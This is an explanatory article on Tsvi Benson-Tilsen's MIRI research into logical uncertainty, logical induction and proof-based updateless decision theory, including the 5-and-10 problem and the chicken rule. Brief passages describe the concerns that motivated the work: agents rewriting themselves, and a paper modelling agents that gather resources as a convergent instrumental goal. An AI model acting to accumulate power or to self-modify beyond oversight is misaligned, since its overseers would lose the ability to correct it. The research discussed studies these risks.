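# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's MIRI work on logical uncertainty and decision theory

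## What did Benson-Tilsen work on at MIRI, and what problems was the work meant to solve?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician who worked for several years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Between 2014 and about 2017, Benson-Tilsen published papers and notes on ideal reasoning and choice through MIRI, alone and with colleagues. They report no experiments, and their algorithms are far too slow for practical use.

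The work starts from two gaps in the standard theories. Probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it cannot represent uncertainty about a calculation the reasoner has not finished. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, has difficulty when the world contains a prediction or a copy of the agent that is choosing. The gaps are connected because an agent that asks what would happen if it acted differently is asking about the output of its own program, which logic already determines. To consider that question, the agent has to be able to doubt a logical fact.

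### Doubt about unfinished calculations

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a program we know. We might be unable to predict the output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd and we have not calculated it. We can only learn the result of the coin toss by looking, but we can work out the digit by thinking alone. Uncertainty about the digit is an example of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about a statement whose truth logic already determines but the reasoner has not yet worked out.

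Probability theory works well for the coin but not for the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let φ be the statement "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies it, and a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. The reasoner must therefore give φ a probability of 0 or 1, although anyone who has not computed the digit would sensibly say about 10%.

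The assumption behind this is usually called *logical omniscience*. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) says that almost all formal theories of intelligence make it. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950, and later writers proposed suspending the law Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. That removes the contradiction but leaves the harder question of which probability to assign in the meantime. If a mathematical statement belongs to a class whose members have turned out true 25% of the time, a quick estimate of its probability should be near 0.25, but suspending the law doesn't provide that estimate.

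Logicians have an exact description of the omniscient reasoner. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define a *coherent distribution*, relative to some set of axioms, as a function P that gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1 and meets two conditions:

- If φ is a theorem, then P(φ) = 1.
- If it is a theorem that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

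For example, a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute may have probability 0.3, and its negation 0.7. But if a program f halts and outputs 4, then "f outputs 4" has probability 1, because a step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof. A coherent distribution therefore describes the beliefs a reasoner would reach after thinking forever. No program can compute such a distribution, but a program can approach one in the limit. This is a weak requirement, because the program could assign arbitrary probabilities to "f outputs 4" until it finishes running f.

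### Choice in a world that contains predictions

The standard example of a problem for decision theory is *Newcomb's problem*. In a version with small payoffs, a clear box holds $1. A closed box holds $10 if a reliable predictor, having studied the agent, expected it to take only the closed box, and holds nothing otherwise. After the predictor has made its prediction and left, the agent may take either the closed box or both boxes.

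| | Predictor expected "closed box only" | Predictor expected "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $10 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $11 | $1 |

Causal decision theory, one of the two most common decision theories, ranks actions by what they cause. The agent's choice can't change what is in the closed box, and taking both boxes pays $1 more whatever the closed box contains, so the theory recommends taking both. Yet agents who do so usually get $1, while agents who take only the closed box usually get $10. The predictor need not be very accurate for taking one box to do better on average. If it is right with probability q whichever choice the agent makes, agents who take one box average 10q dollars and agents who take both average 1 + 10(1 − q), so taking one box does better whenever q is above 0.55.

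Philosophers disagree about whether this is a fault in the theory. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a later theory from MIRI, argues that when both boxes are transparent, taking both is the rational act because the agent is certain to gain by it, even though most people who reason this way end up poorer. The central issue is whether one is evaluating an act or a program. Someone who can see what is in both boxes can fairly ask which act pays more, but MIRI's researchers were interested in which program will do better, a question that makes sense for someone writing the agent's program before any predictor has looked at it.

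The programmer Vladimir Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem as a few lines of code in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The code calls the agent's program once to fill the box and again to collect the reward. Because the same program runs both times, a change in its output affects both steps.

That idea is the core of *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai posted it on the forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009, before the theory was named. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S, with access to its own source code, that receives an input X and must return an output Y. Any program that calls S, or a logically equivalent algorithm, on X will then receive Y. So for each possible Y, S works out how the programs it cares about would run, and it returns the Y with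 the highest expected utility.

Dai's first example shows where the word "updateless" comes from. If a fair coin lands heads, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100. An algorithm that pays ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an algorithm that refuses ends with $100 in both cases. An agent that learns the coin came up heads and then discards the tails branch sees only a loss of $100, so it refuses. Dai's agent pays because it keeps both branches in the calculation.

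In its later form, UDT uses the agent's prior beliefs to select a whole *policy*, a mapping from possible observations to actions. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes an agent that computes, for each policy π, the expected utility of the universe conditional on the statement that its own algorithm always follows π. The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected utility.

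The agent has to know what follows from its algorithm returning Y, but this is a mathematical question that it usually cannot answer for certain. Dai called handling this uncertainty an open problem and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the probabilities. Much of Benson-Tilsen's work at MIRI concerns what could serve as that subroutine.

### Proofs, Löb's theorem and the halting oracle

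An agent can avoid probabilities by looking for proofs about what its actions lead to. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, strong enough to prove facts about what computer programs do. It proves that 2 + 2 = 4, and also that a program which adds 2 and 2 and prints the sum will print 4. A statement is *provable* in PA if some finite chain of steps leads to it from the axioms. Since one can encode such chains as numbers, "PA proves φ" is itself a statement of arithmetic, which logicians write □φ. For instance, □(2 + 2 = 4) means that some number encodes a proof of 2 + 2 = 4.

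By *Löb's theorem*, PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true") only when it also proves φ itself. This has strange consequences for programs that reason about themselves. One example is a program that searches for a PA proof that it will output 1, and outputs 1 if it finds such a proof. PA can prove from the source code that if such a proof exists, the program outputs 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program outputs 1, so the search finds a proof, which causes the program to output 1. Benson-Tilsen's 2014 report is about a related loop in which an agent that understands its own proof search takes the worse of two actions.

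Proof searches may also never end. If PA is consistent, a program looking for a proof of 0 = 1 would run forever. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that tells an agent whether a given statement is provable. Asked about 0 = 1, it answers "no" at once. No real program can do this for every statement, so results about agents with oracles concern the logic of choice and not computing time.

### Why MIRI thought this mattered for safe AI

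Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which sets out MIRI's research agenda, puts decision theory and logical uncertainty under the heading "Highly Reliable Agent Designs". Its introduction, reproduced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, names three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, formally specifying good goals, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. Benson-Tilsen's topics belong to the first challenge.

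MIRI's researchers worried partly about self-modification. An agent that refuses to pay in Dai's coin example would have wanted, before the toss, to be an agent that pays. That gives it an incentive to rewrite itself, which LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls inherently risky. A check of the original program may not apply to the new one. The researchers wanted decision procedures with *reflective stability*, meaning that an agent able to change itself would keep using them.

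A more modest hope was to model human beings properly. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement of "Logical Induction", gives the example of an AI that learns what people want by watching them. If a person makes a losing move at chess and the AI models them as a perfect reasoner, it has to conclude that they wanted to lose. The AI needs to model the person as someone who knows the rules but has not worked out everything that follows from them.

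The broadest argument was that engineers can build robust systems more easily if they can relate their heuristics to an ideal algorithm they understand. The precedent offered was Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out. The 2016 announcement credits the theory with giving rise to practical "ensemble" methods, which combine many predictors. *Logical Induction* likewise says that useful ensemble methods can be derived from it, and calls the theory's basic idiom commonplace in statistics and machine learning. But even if the methods can be derived from the theory, engineers may have arrived at the idiom by themselves. None of these arguments shows that AI designers will fail without a theory of logical uncertainty, and the authors did not say they would. They offered a first step and described its bearing on decision-making as work still to do.

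### Chronology and authorship

Benson-Tilsen's first MIRI publication, the report on UDT, is dated 22 August 2014. MIRI released it on 30 October 2014 in *New report*, which described Benson-Tilsen as a research associate. In November 2015, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a paper on a different subject, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, and described Benson-Tilsen as a "MIRI associate and UC Berkeley PhD candidate". In that paper, published in the proceedings of a 2016 workshop, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent in a universe of separate regions. They prove that when gathering resources from a region yields at least as much as it uses, an agent indifferent to that region loses nothing by gathering them and often gains. They acknowledge that real physics has no such independent regions. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how far theorems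 like this bear on the actual danger from AI.

The same few people wrote most of the papers on logical uncertainty, so it is easy to get their authorship wrong. MIRI's *New paper* named six authors when the Benford test paper was first released in 2015: Scott Garrabrant, Siddharth Bhaskar, Abram Demski, Joanna Garrabrant, George Koleszarik and Evan Lloyd. Benson-Tilsen was not among them, but is second of the seven authors on the version in the proceedings of the AGI-16 conference, held in New York in July 2016. "Inductive Coherence", also from 2016, is by Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Demski and Nate Soares, without Benson-Tilsen. "Logical Induction" followed on 12 September 2016, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor. MIRI's announcement credits Garrabrant with developing the idea.

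Benson-Tilsen was still a research associate that autumn, according to the participants' list for *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, a public question session, and became a full-time employee in June 2017. MIRI's staff page from that period lists Benson-Tilsen as on leave from the doctoral programme of Berkeley's Group in Logic and the Methodology of Science, with research interests in logical uncertainty, logical counterfactuals and reflectively stable decision-making. In July 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented logical induction in a shorter conference paper by the same five authors. The main results therefore all date from Benson-Tilsen's time as an outside associate.

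Besides the papers, there are informal notes on MIRI's research forum, including one that states the open problem of thin logical priors. Benson-Tilsen lists them in *Index of some decision theory posts*, but the index later grew to cover the field in general, so a post's inclusion does not show who wrote it.

The bibliography dblp, in a version from April 2024, lists nothing by Benson-Tilsen after the 2017 conference paper. It covers journals, conferences and preprints, and omits even the 2014 report, so it would not include forum posts or the later essays on minds. The profile and podcast description below do not settle when Benson-Tilsen's post at MIRI ended. Manifund's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, a profile in Benson-Tilsen's own words, lists "former AGI alignment at MIRI" without a year. Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025),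 a podcast description, mentions seven years there, which would end in 2021 if counted from the associate's post in 2014, or in mid-2024 if counted from June 2017. Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) reports that MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team at about the later date, but it does not mention Benson-Tilsen.

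## How can an agent that understands its own proof search be led to the worse action?

Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem came with an agent that chooses its action by searching for proofs. The agent has its own source code and that of the universe U, and it uses a halting oracle to determine which statements PA proves. For each action, it looks for a payoff u such that PA proves "if the agent takes this action, U returns u". Once it has found a payoff for every action, it takes the action with the highest payoff. The full agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has one more rule, which prevents a problem that this simpler version can run into.

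Suppose U returns 5 if the agent takes the "5-action" and 10 if it takes the "10-action". PA can prove both facts from the code of U, so the agent ought to take the 10-action. But in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if PA proves that the agent does not take the 10-action, it also proves "if the agent takes the 10-action, U returns 0", and the same statement with any other number in place of 0. Such a statement is a *spurious counterfactual*, meaning that it holds only because the agent provably does not take the action. An agent that accepts the first value it finds for an action may accept one of these and choose the 5-action. MIRI's researchers call this the *5-and-10 problem*.

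### The proof that the agent takes 5

Benson-Tilsen sets out the argument as a series of steps that PA itself can carry out:

1. If the agent takes the 5-action, U pays 5. This follows from the code of U.
2. The agent will find the proof of step 1. **(Needs the search order.)**
3. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5-action. Then PA also proves that it does not take the 10-action, and therefore that the 10-action pays 0.
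4. The agent will find that proof about the 10-action, and will find it before any proof of a different payoff. **(Needs the search order.)**
5. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5-action.

Steps 3 to 5 show that if PA proves the agent takes the 5-action, then the agent takes it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent takes the 5-action. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent does take the 5-action. The agent has made no logical mistake. Even "if the agent takes the 10-action, U pays 0" is true, because the agent doesn't take the 10-action.

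The two marked steps go from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find it", which requires the agent to know a lot about its own search. These steps cannot always be valid. If they were, the same argument with the actions swapped would prove that the agent takes the 10-action, and PA would be inconsistent.

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger, and builds a concrete case without an oracle. A separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes the action it recommends. Q searches for a proof of X, the statement that the agent gets 5 if it takes the 5-action and at most 5 if it does not. If X is provable, Q finds the proof, the agent takes the 5-action and gets 5, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, so the agent receives a valid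 proof and gets 5.

This can happen even if nobody designed Q maliciously. If U runs a long calculation before returning the 10, the natural proof that the 10-action is better has to cover that calculation, but the spurious proof can omit it. A search that begins with short proofs may then find the spurious one first.

### Playing chicken

Slepnev's agent applies its extra rule before it searches for payoffs. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action at once. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong's work on decision theory, had arrived at this rule in April 2011, wording it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The rule is usually called *playing chicken with the universe*.

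The agent never has to apply the rule. If PA proved that the agent would not take the 10-action, the rule would make the agent take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. A sound PA therefore contains no such proof, which also rules out the spurious counterfactuals that depend on one. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent can then find only the payoffs 5 and 10.

An earlier version of the agent had limited the length of the proofs it considered, but the limit was an arbitrary number that could not be derived from the universe's code. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested instead rejecting a conditional if the most economical way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Slepnev replied that altering the formal system could make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the exact order in which the agent enumerates proofs, and "we have no idea how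 to talk formally about such things". Benson-Tilsen studies the simplest case of that problem in his report.

### Trying payoffs in a known order

An agent with a halting oracle can tell whether a proof exists, so the only order that matters is the order in which it asks about payoffs. Benson-Tilsen's agent goes down a fixed list of possible payoffs for each action, asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to each payoff, and stores the first one for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action.

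The universe's payoff must depend only on which action the agent takes, not on how the agent chose it. The universe must also be *transparent*, meaning that PA can prove the actual payoff of each action.

Call an action's true payoff u and the first payoff on its list f, the "first guess". The central lemma is that the agent always stores either u or f. Transparency ensures that PA proves the action has payoff u, so the search stops at u or earlier. If it stops earlier, PA has proved two different payoffs for the same action. Since U can take only one value, PA also proves that the agent does not take the action. PA then proves every payoff for that action, including f, so the agent stores f.

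The theorem that follows predicts the agent's choice from the u and f of each action. Say that one payoff *beats* another if it is larger, or if they are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action. Then:

- Action a is *above* action b if a's true payoff beats b's true payoff.
- Action a *dominates* action b if a's true payoff and a's first guess both beat b's first guess.
- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

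Benson-Tilsen proves that there is always exactly one safe action and that the agent takes it. The Löbian half of the proof relies on domination. Suppose a dominates b and PA proves that the agent does not take b. The agent then stores its first guess for b. For a, it stores either the true payoff or its first guess, and both are higher than the entry for b, so it does not take b. By Löb's theorem, PA proves without that assumption that the agent does not take b. The other half of the proof shows that the agent can choose a worse action over a better one only if the worse action dominates the better one.

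In the 5-and-10 problem, let the possible payoffs be 0, 5 and 10, and give the 10-action the higher number.

| First guess for the 5-action | First guess for the 10-action | Does the 5-action dominate? | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes: its true payoff and its guess are both 5, which beats 0 | 5-action |
| 0 | 0 | No: its guess of 0 loses the tie | 10-action |
| 10 | 10 | No: its true payoff of 5 does not beat 10 | 10-action |

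The first row is the failure described above. In the second row the agent gets 10, but partly by luck. PA proves that the agent does not take the 5-action, so the agent stores a payoff of 0 for it instead of the actual 5. This error does no harm here, but if the 5-action had the higher number, the tie-break would favor it, and the same two guesses would lead the agent to take it.

In the third row, where every first guess is the highest possible payoff or a formal infinity that beats every payoff, the agent always gets the best result available. Suppose the first guesses are infinity. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would store infinity for that action. It would then have to choose an action with infinity stored for it, which PA had proved it would not take. This is another form of playing chicken, since the agent favors any action that PA rules out.

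The report's final corollary is that no other first guesses guarantee the best payoff. If some possible payoff y is higher than the lowest first guess, f, another action might pay y and so dominate the action whose first guess is f. The agent would then never take the dominated action, however much it paid. This argument requires a possible payoff above y, so a very short list of payoffs allows an exception. For example, with two actions and possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, first guesses of 10 for the lower-numbered action and 5 for the higher-numbered one also guarantee the best payoff.

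### A more general result

On 24 November 2014, less than a month after MIRI released the report, Benson-Tilsen posted a stronger theorem on MIRI's research forum and wrote that it "obsoletes that paper". The report dealt with agents that differ only in the order of their lists. The new theorem covers the much wider class of programs that learn about their universe through a *consequences oracle*. Given an action and a payoff, this oracle answers yes if PA proves that the action leads to the payoff. In a transparent universe, it answers yes only to the action's true payoff, unless PA proves that the agent does not take the action, in which case it answers yes to every payoff.

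The theorem applies to *halting agents*, which reach a decision whatever combination of these answers they receive, including combinations that never occur. Benson-Tilsen shows how to predict what such an agent does:

1. Suppose that the oracle says yes to everything, and see which action the agent's program picks.
2. Change the oracle's answers about that action so that it says yes only to the true payoff, and run the program again.
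3. Repeat until the program picks some action for the second time. That is the action the agent really takes.

An agent may pick the 5-action on the first run and pick it again after learning that its payoff is 5. The procedure then stops, and the agent takes the 5-action. It would do the same if the 10-action's payoff were a million, because that action's true payoff never affected the choice. To do better, the agent must switch to the 10-action on the second run, while the oracle still answers yes to every payoff for that action. This means playing chicken, since the oracle would give the same answers if PA had proved that the agent does not take the 10-action.

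The same reasoning works for any number of actions. Benson-Tilsen considers universes in which a table assigns each action a payoff, with no upper limit. A halting agent that does as well as possible in all of them must check, for each action, whether PA proves that the agent will not take it. If PA does, the agent must take that action. Otherwise, it must take the action with the highest provable payoff. The agent can vary only the order of the checks, which may depend on the payoffs of actions it has already checked.

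This uniqueness result applies only to Slepnev's proof-based version of UDT. The theorem compares agents that all learn about the world through the same oracle, so it has no bearing on the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers. Benson-Tilsen also did not know whether the halting condition was too strict, since an agent might fail to halt on answers that never occur and still perform perfectly.

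The transparency condition is a bigger limitation, because it excludes most universes with a second agent, which Benson-Tilsen called the most interesting ones. If the other agent also consults an oracle about PA, its behaviour depends on what PA proves. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. So PA cannot rule out that the other agent's oracle always returns yes, and in general it cannot prove what the other agent will do.

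### Accurate beliefs about oneself

Benson-Tilsen used the same trick in 2015 for a problem about belief. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, starts from coherent distributions over a base theory such as PA. The aim is to find a distribution P whose beliefs about itself are accurate. For example, if P gives a sentence φ probability 0.3, then P should be certain that its probability for φ is between 0.29 and 0.31. Paul Christiano had shown that such distributions exist when "P" is just an extra symbol added to the language. He asked whether P could also have an explicit definition and hold accurate beliefs about that definition.

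The obstacle is that the base theory may be able to prove things about the definition of P. If it proves that P gives φ a probability above 0.5, then P must assign that statement probability 1, even if the value that would otherwise work for φ is 0.3. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen's definition therefore begins by searching for any proof in the base theory that rules out some finite pattern of behaviour by P. If the search finds one, P behaves in the way the proof rules out. A consistent theory can therefore contain no such proof, just as PA, if sound, never proves that a chicken-playing agent will avoid an action. Because the base theory cannot rule out any finite pattern of behaviour by P, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable distribution exists, and a program with a halting oracle can compute one. An ordinary program could not, because a program that computed a coherent distribution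 over PA could also separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes, which is known to be impossible.

The drawback is that the base theory can prove almost nothing specific about P. The post concedes that this weakens the main potential use of such a distribution, because an agent would want to reason concretely about its own beliefs within its theory. A commenter was less worried, arguing that as long as the distribution is not dogmatically wrong about itself, it can be updated on observations of itself, so what the theory proves may not matter. The commenter allowed that more thought might change this view, and thought the next step was a distribution that assigns some probability to its own accuracy.

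Benson-Tilsen posted a result of that kind in December 2015, using a weaker form of accuracy. Under this form, a distribution's expectation of its own expectation of a quantity must be correct, but the distribution can still spread probability over different values of that expectation. If its expectation is 5, for example, it can assign equal probability to that expectation being 4 or 6, because these average to 5. Benson-Tilsen proved that some distribution has this property for a certain class of quantities and also assigns probability 1 to having it, which the stricter form of accuracy does not allow. However, the new proof went back to treating the expectation as an extra symbol, and Benson-Tilsen was unsure whether the earlier method could define it explicitly.

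### Is the agent sabotaging itself?

Benson-Tilsen was not satisfied with playing chicken. The agent seems to deliberately damage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the rule is reflectively stable, since an agent able to edit its own code might delete it. The commenter's reply about distributions helps little here because, unlike a distribution, an agent that reasons only by proof cannot learn from observation what its theory cannot prove.

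Later versions drop the explicit rule. Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014) writes the agent in *provability logic*, in which □ means "PA proves". Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* translates a small example. A stands for "the agent takes action 1" and U for "the payoff is 10". A universe that pays 10 for action 1 and 5 otherwise becomes U ↔ A. An agent that takes action 1 exactly when it can prove that doing so pays 10 becomes A ↔ □(A → U). Replacing U with A gives A ↔ □(A → A). Since A → A is provable, A is true, and the agent gets 10.

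With more actions, Slepnev's new agent collects every provable pair of an action and an outcome, and picks the pair with the best outcome. In the comments, Slepnev said that the chicken rule "is gone now" and that he could not recall why they had needed it. Someone replied that the 2011 agent had looked for only one payoff per action, so a bad spurious payoff could hide the true one. The new agent finds every provable payoff. It may still find spurious counterfactuals, but only when it gets the best possible outcome anyway. One commenter concluded from this that only the "malignant" spurious counterfactuals need to be eliminated.

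It is debatable whether the agent really does without the rule. If it could prove that it would not take an action, it could also prove that the action led to the best outcome, which would push it towards taking that action. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses a similar agent, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. In the terms of Benson-Tilsen's report, which the paper cites, every first guess this agent makes is the highest possible payoff.

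They also show that the method works only when an agent examines itself. Suppose the method is used to find the best choice for a simple program that always picks "low", when "high" pays 3, "medium" pays 2 and "low" pays 1. PA proves that the program does not pick "medium", and so proves that if the program picked "medium", it would get 3. If the search checks "medium" before "high", it returns "medium" as the best choice.

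Even when the agent examines itself, the hidden rule can distort its view of the actions it does not take. Let action 2 pay 5. Let action 1 pay 10, unless PA proves that the agent will not take action 1, in which case it pays 0. By a Löbian argument, PA proves that an agent of this kind takes action 1 only if PA has proved that it won't. The agent therefore concludes that action 1 pays 0, and takes action 2. Yet if the agent did take action 1, PA would not have proved that it won't, so action 1 would seem to earn 10. This does not contradict Benson-Tilsen's theorems, because the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on its action. It does show that an agent trying to work out what would happen if it took an action can end up working out what would happen if the chicken rule had fired.

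Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the problem either. The agent then calculates its expected utility given each action, which means dividing by zero if it is sure it will not take that action. Benson-Tilsen considered a matching rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it assigns probability 0. But in the framework Christiano and colleagues developed for probabilities over logical theories, this rule might only raise the probability from zero to an infinitesimal. Benson-Tilsen took these difficulties as "some small evidence" that a logically omniscient agent cannot avoid crippling its self-knowledge, and as a reason to look for a theory of agents that have not yet worked out everything their beliefs imply.

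## How does logical induction put probabilities on unproved statements?

Dai's version of UDT relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply probabilities for unproved statements. By April 2016, MIRI's researchers had two partial replacements for it. According to MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, a reasoner should notice both how often claims of a certain kind turn out to be true and how claims are logically related, before it can prove the claims themselves. The researchers had a method for each ability, but the two methods had little in common and looked hard to combine.

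### Frequencies and logical relations

The *Benford test* concerns how often numbers begin with the digit 1. By Benford's law, the proportion in many large collections is log₁₀(2), or about 30.1%. The test applies this to the sequence 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on, where the arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. The first number is 27, the second is about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, whose first digit nobody can compute. An algorithm passes if the probability it gives to "the nth number starts with a 1" approaches log₁₀(2) as n grows, even though it has far too little time to compute the number.

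The Benford test paper describes an algorithm that passes the test, assuming that the first digits follow Benford's law and that no fast program can pick out a subset of them that doesn't. MIRI calls the test a limited early version of the more general problem of predicting the results of large computations from those of small ones.

A reasoner that looks only at frequencies can contradict itself by giving high probabilities to two incompatible claims. This happens when each claim resembles a different set of statements that are usually true.

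*Inductive coherence* deals with this second kind of pattern. In the paper of that name, Garrabrant and colleagues consider lists of sentences that a program can write out quickly, reaching the nth sentence in a time polynomial in n. The proofs may be far longer. If Mₙ(φ) is the probability of φ after n rounds of computation, there are three conditions:

1. The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
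2. If each sentence in such a list provably implies the next, Mₙ(φₙ) settles down to a limit.
3. If three such lists provide, for every n, three sentences of which provably exactly one is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

If every ψₙ and χₙ is a contradiction, the third condition implies that the probabilities of easily listed theorems approach 1. But the conditions don't determine what probabilities to give the possible values of a digit of pi. The ten probabilities have to add up to about 1, but each could be 0.1, or 7 could get 0.91 and the others 0.01 each.

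### Prices, traders and exploitation

Five months later, *Logical Induction* derived both abilities from a single requirement. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.60 means a probability of 60%. The reasoner publishes new prices every day and has to buy or sell shares at those prices.

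Meanwhile, a *deductive process* slowly reveals theorems. It is a growing series of finite sets D₁, D₂, D₃, …. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is for the prices to become sensible well before the theorems appear in these sets.

A *trader* is a program that writes an order for each day n in time polynomial in n. The order can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's, but it must vary continuously with them. To see why, let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below $0.50". Traders should buy χ if its price is below $0.50, because χ is then true, and sell it otherwise, because χ is then false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance the market. A continuous order must pass through zero between buying and selling, so there is a price at which the trader does nothing.

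A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted, so the definition of exploitation considers what its holdings would be worth in every *plausible world*. A plausible world on day n assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything in Dₙ true. The trader's cash and shares have a definite value in each such world. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, are bounded below but not above. This means its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains have no limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

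A trader can profit even from sentences that PA never proves or disproves. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

An old argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that you don't can get you to accept such bets, so only someone who knows every logical fact is safe. The requirement in logical induction is weaker, because it calls for protection only against bookmakers with limited computing time.

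### A trader that buys slow theorems

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Let φₙ be the statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. A computer can write down φₙ quickly, and running the program on input n yields a proof of φₙ in PA. Suppose the proof of φₙ arrives on day 2ⁿ, and the market always prices φₙ at $0.60 on day n.

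A trader buys one share of φ₁ on day 1. The proof arrives on day 2, so the share is now worth $1 in every plausible world and the trader has gained $0.40. It then buys φ₂ and waits until day 4, buys φ₄ and waits until day 16, and buys φ₁₆ and waits until day 65,536. It never holds more than one unproved share, so it never risks more than $0.60, and it gains $0.40 each time a proof arrives. Its worth grows without limit, so it exploits the market.

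The trader has to limit its open positions. If it bought a share every day, it would have spent $614.40 by day 1,024, and only ten of the shares would have paid off. In a plausible world where the other statements are false, it would be down $604.40. This possible loss would keep growing, so the trader would not meet the definition of exploiting the market.

The same strategy works against any price that stays below $1. At $0.99 the trader gains a cent each time, which is still unlimited in the long run. In a logical inductor, the price of φₙ on day n must therefore approach $1, although the proof only arrives on day 2ⁿ. (A full proof needs a trader whose order grows gradually as the price falls, to satisfy the continuity rule.)

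### How the algorithm chooses prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that simulates the traders and sets prices that none of them can exploit. The algorithm can list every polynomial-time trader by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. If a trader's program exceeds its limit on some day, the trader makes no trade that day.

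A *budgeter* then caps each trader's losses. Given a budget of b dollars, it scales down the trader's order so that the trader loses at most b dollars in total in any plausible world. If the trader would never have lost that much, the budgeter changes nothing.

Next, a *trading firm* combines all the traders. Starting on day k, it includes one copy of the kth trader for every whole-number budget b, with weight 2^(−k−b). The firm can lose at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars on each copy, and these amounts add up to $2 over all k and b. If any trader exploits the market, so does one of its budgeted copies. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, and its total losses are at most $2, so it exploits the market too. The program therefore only has to stop the firm from exploiting the market.

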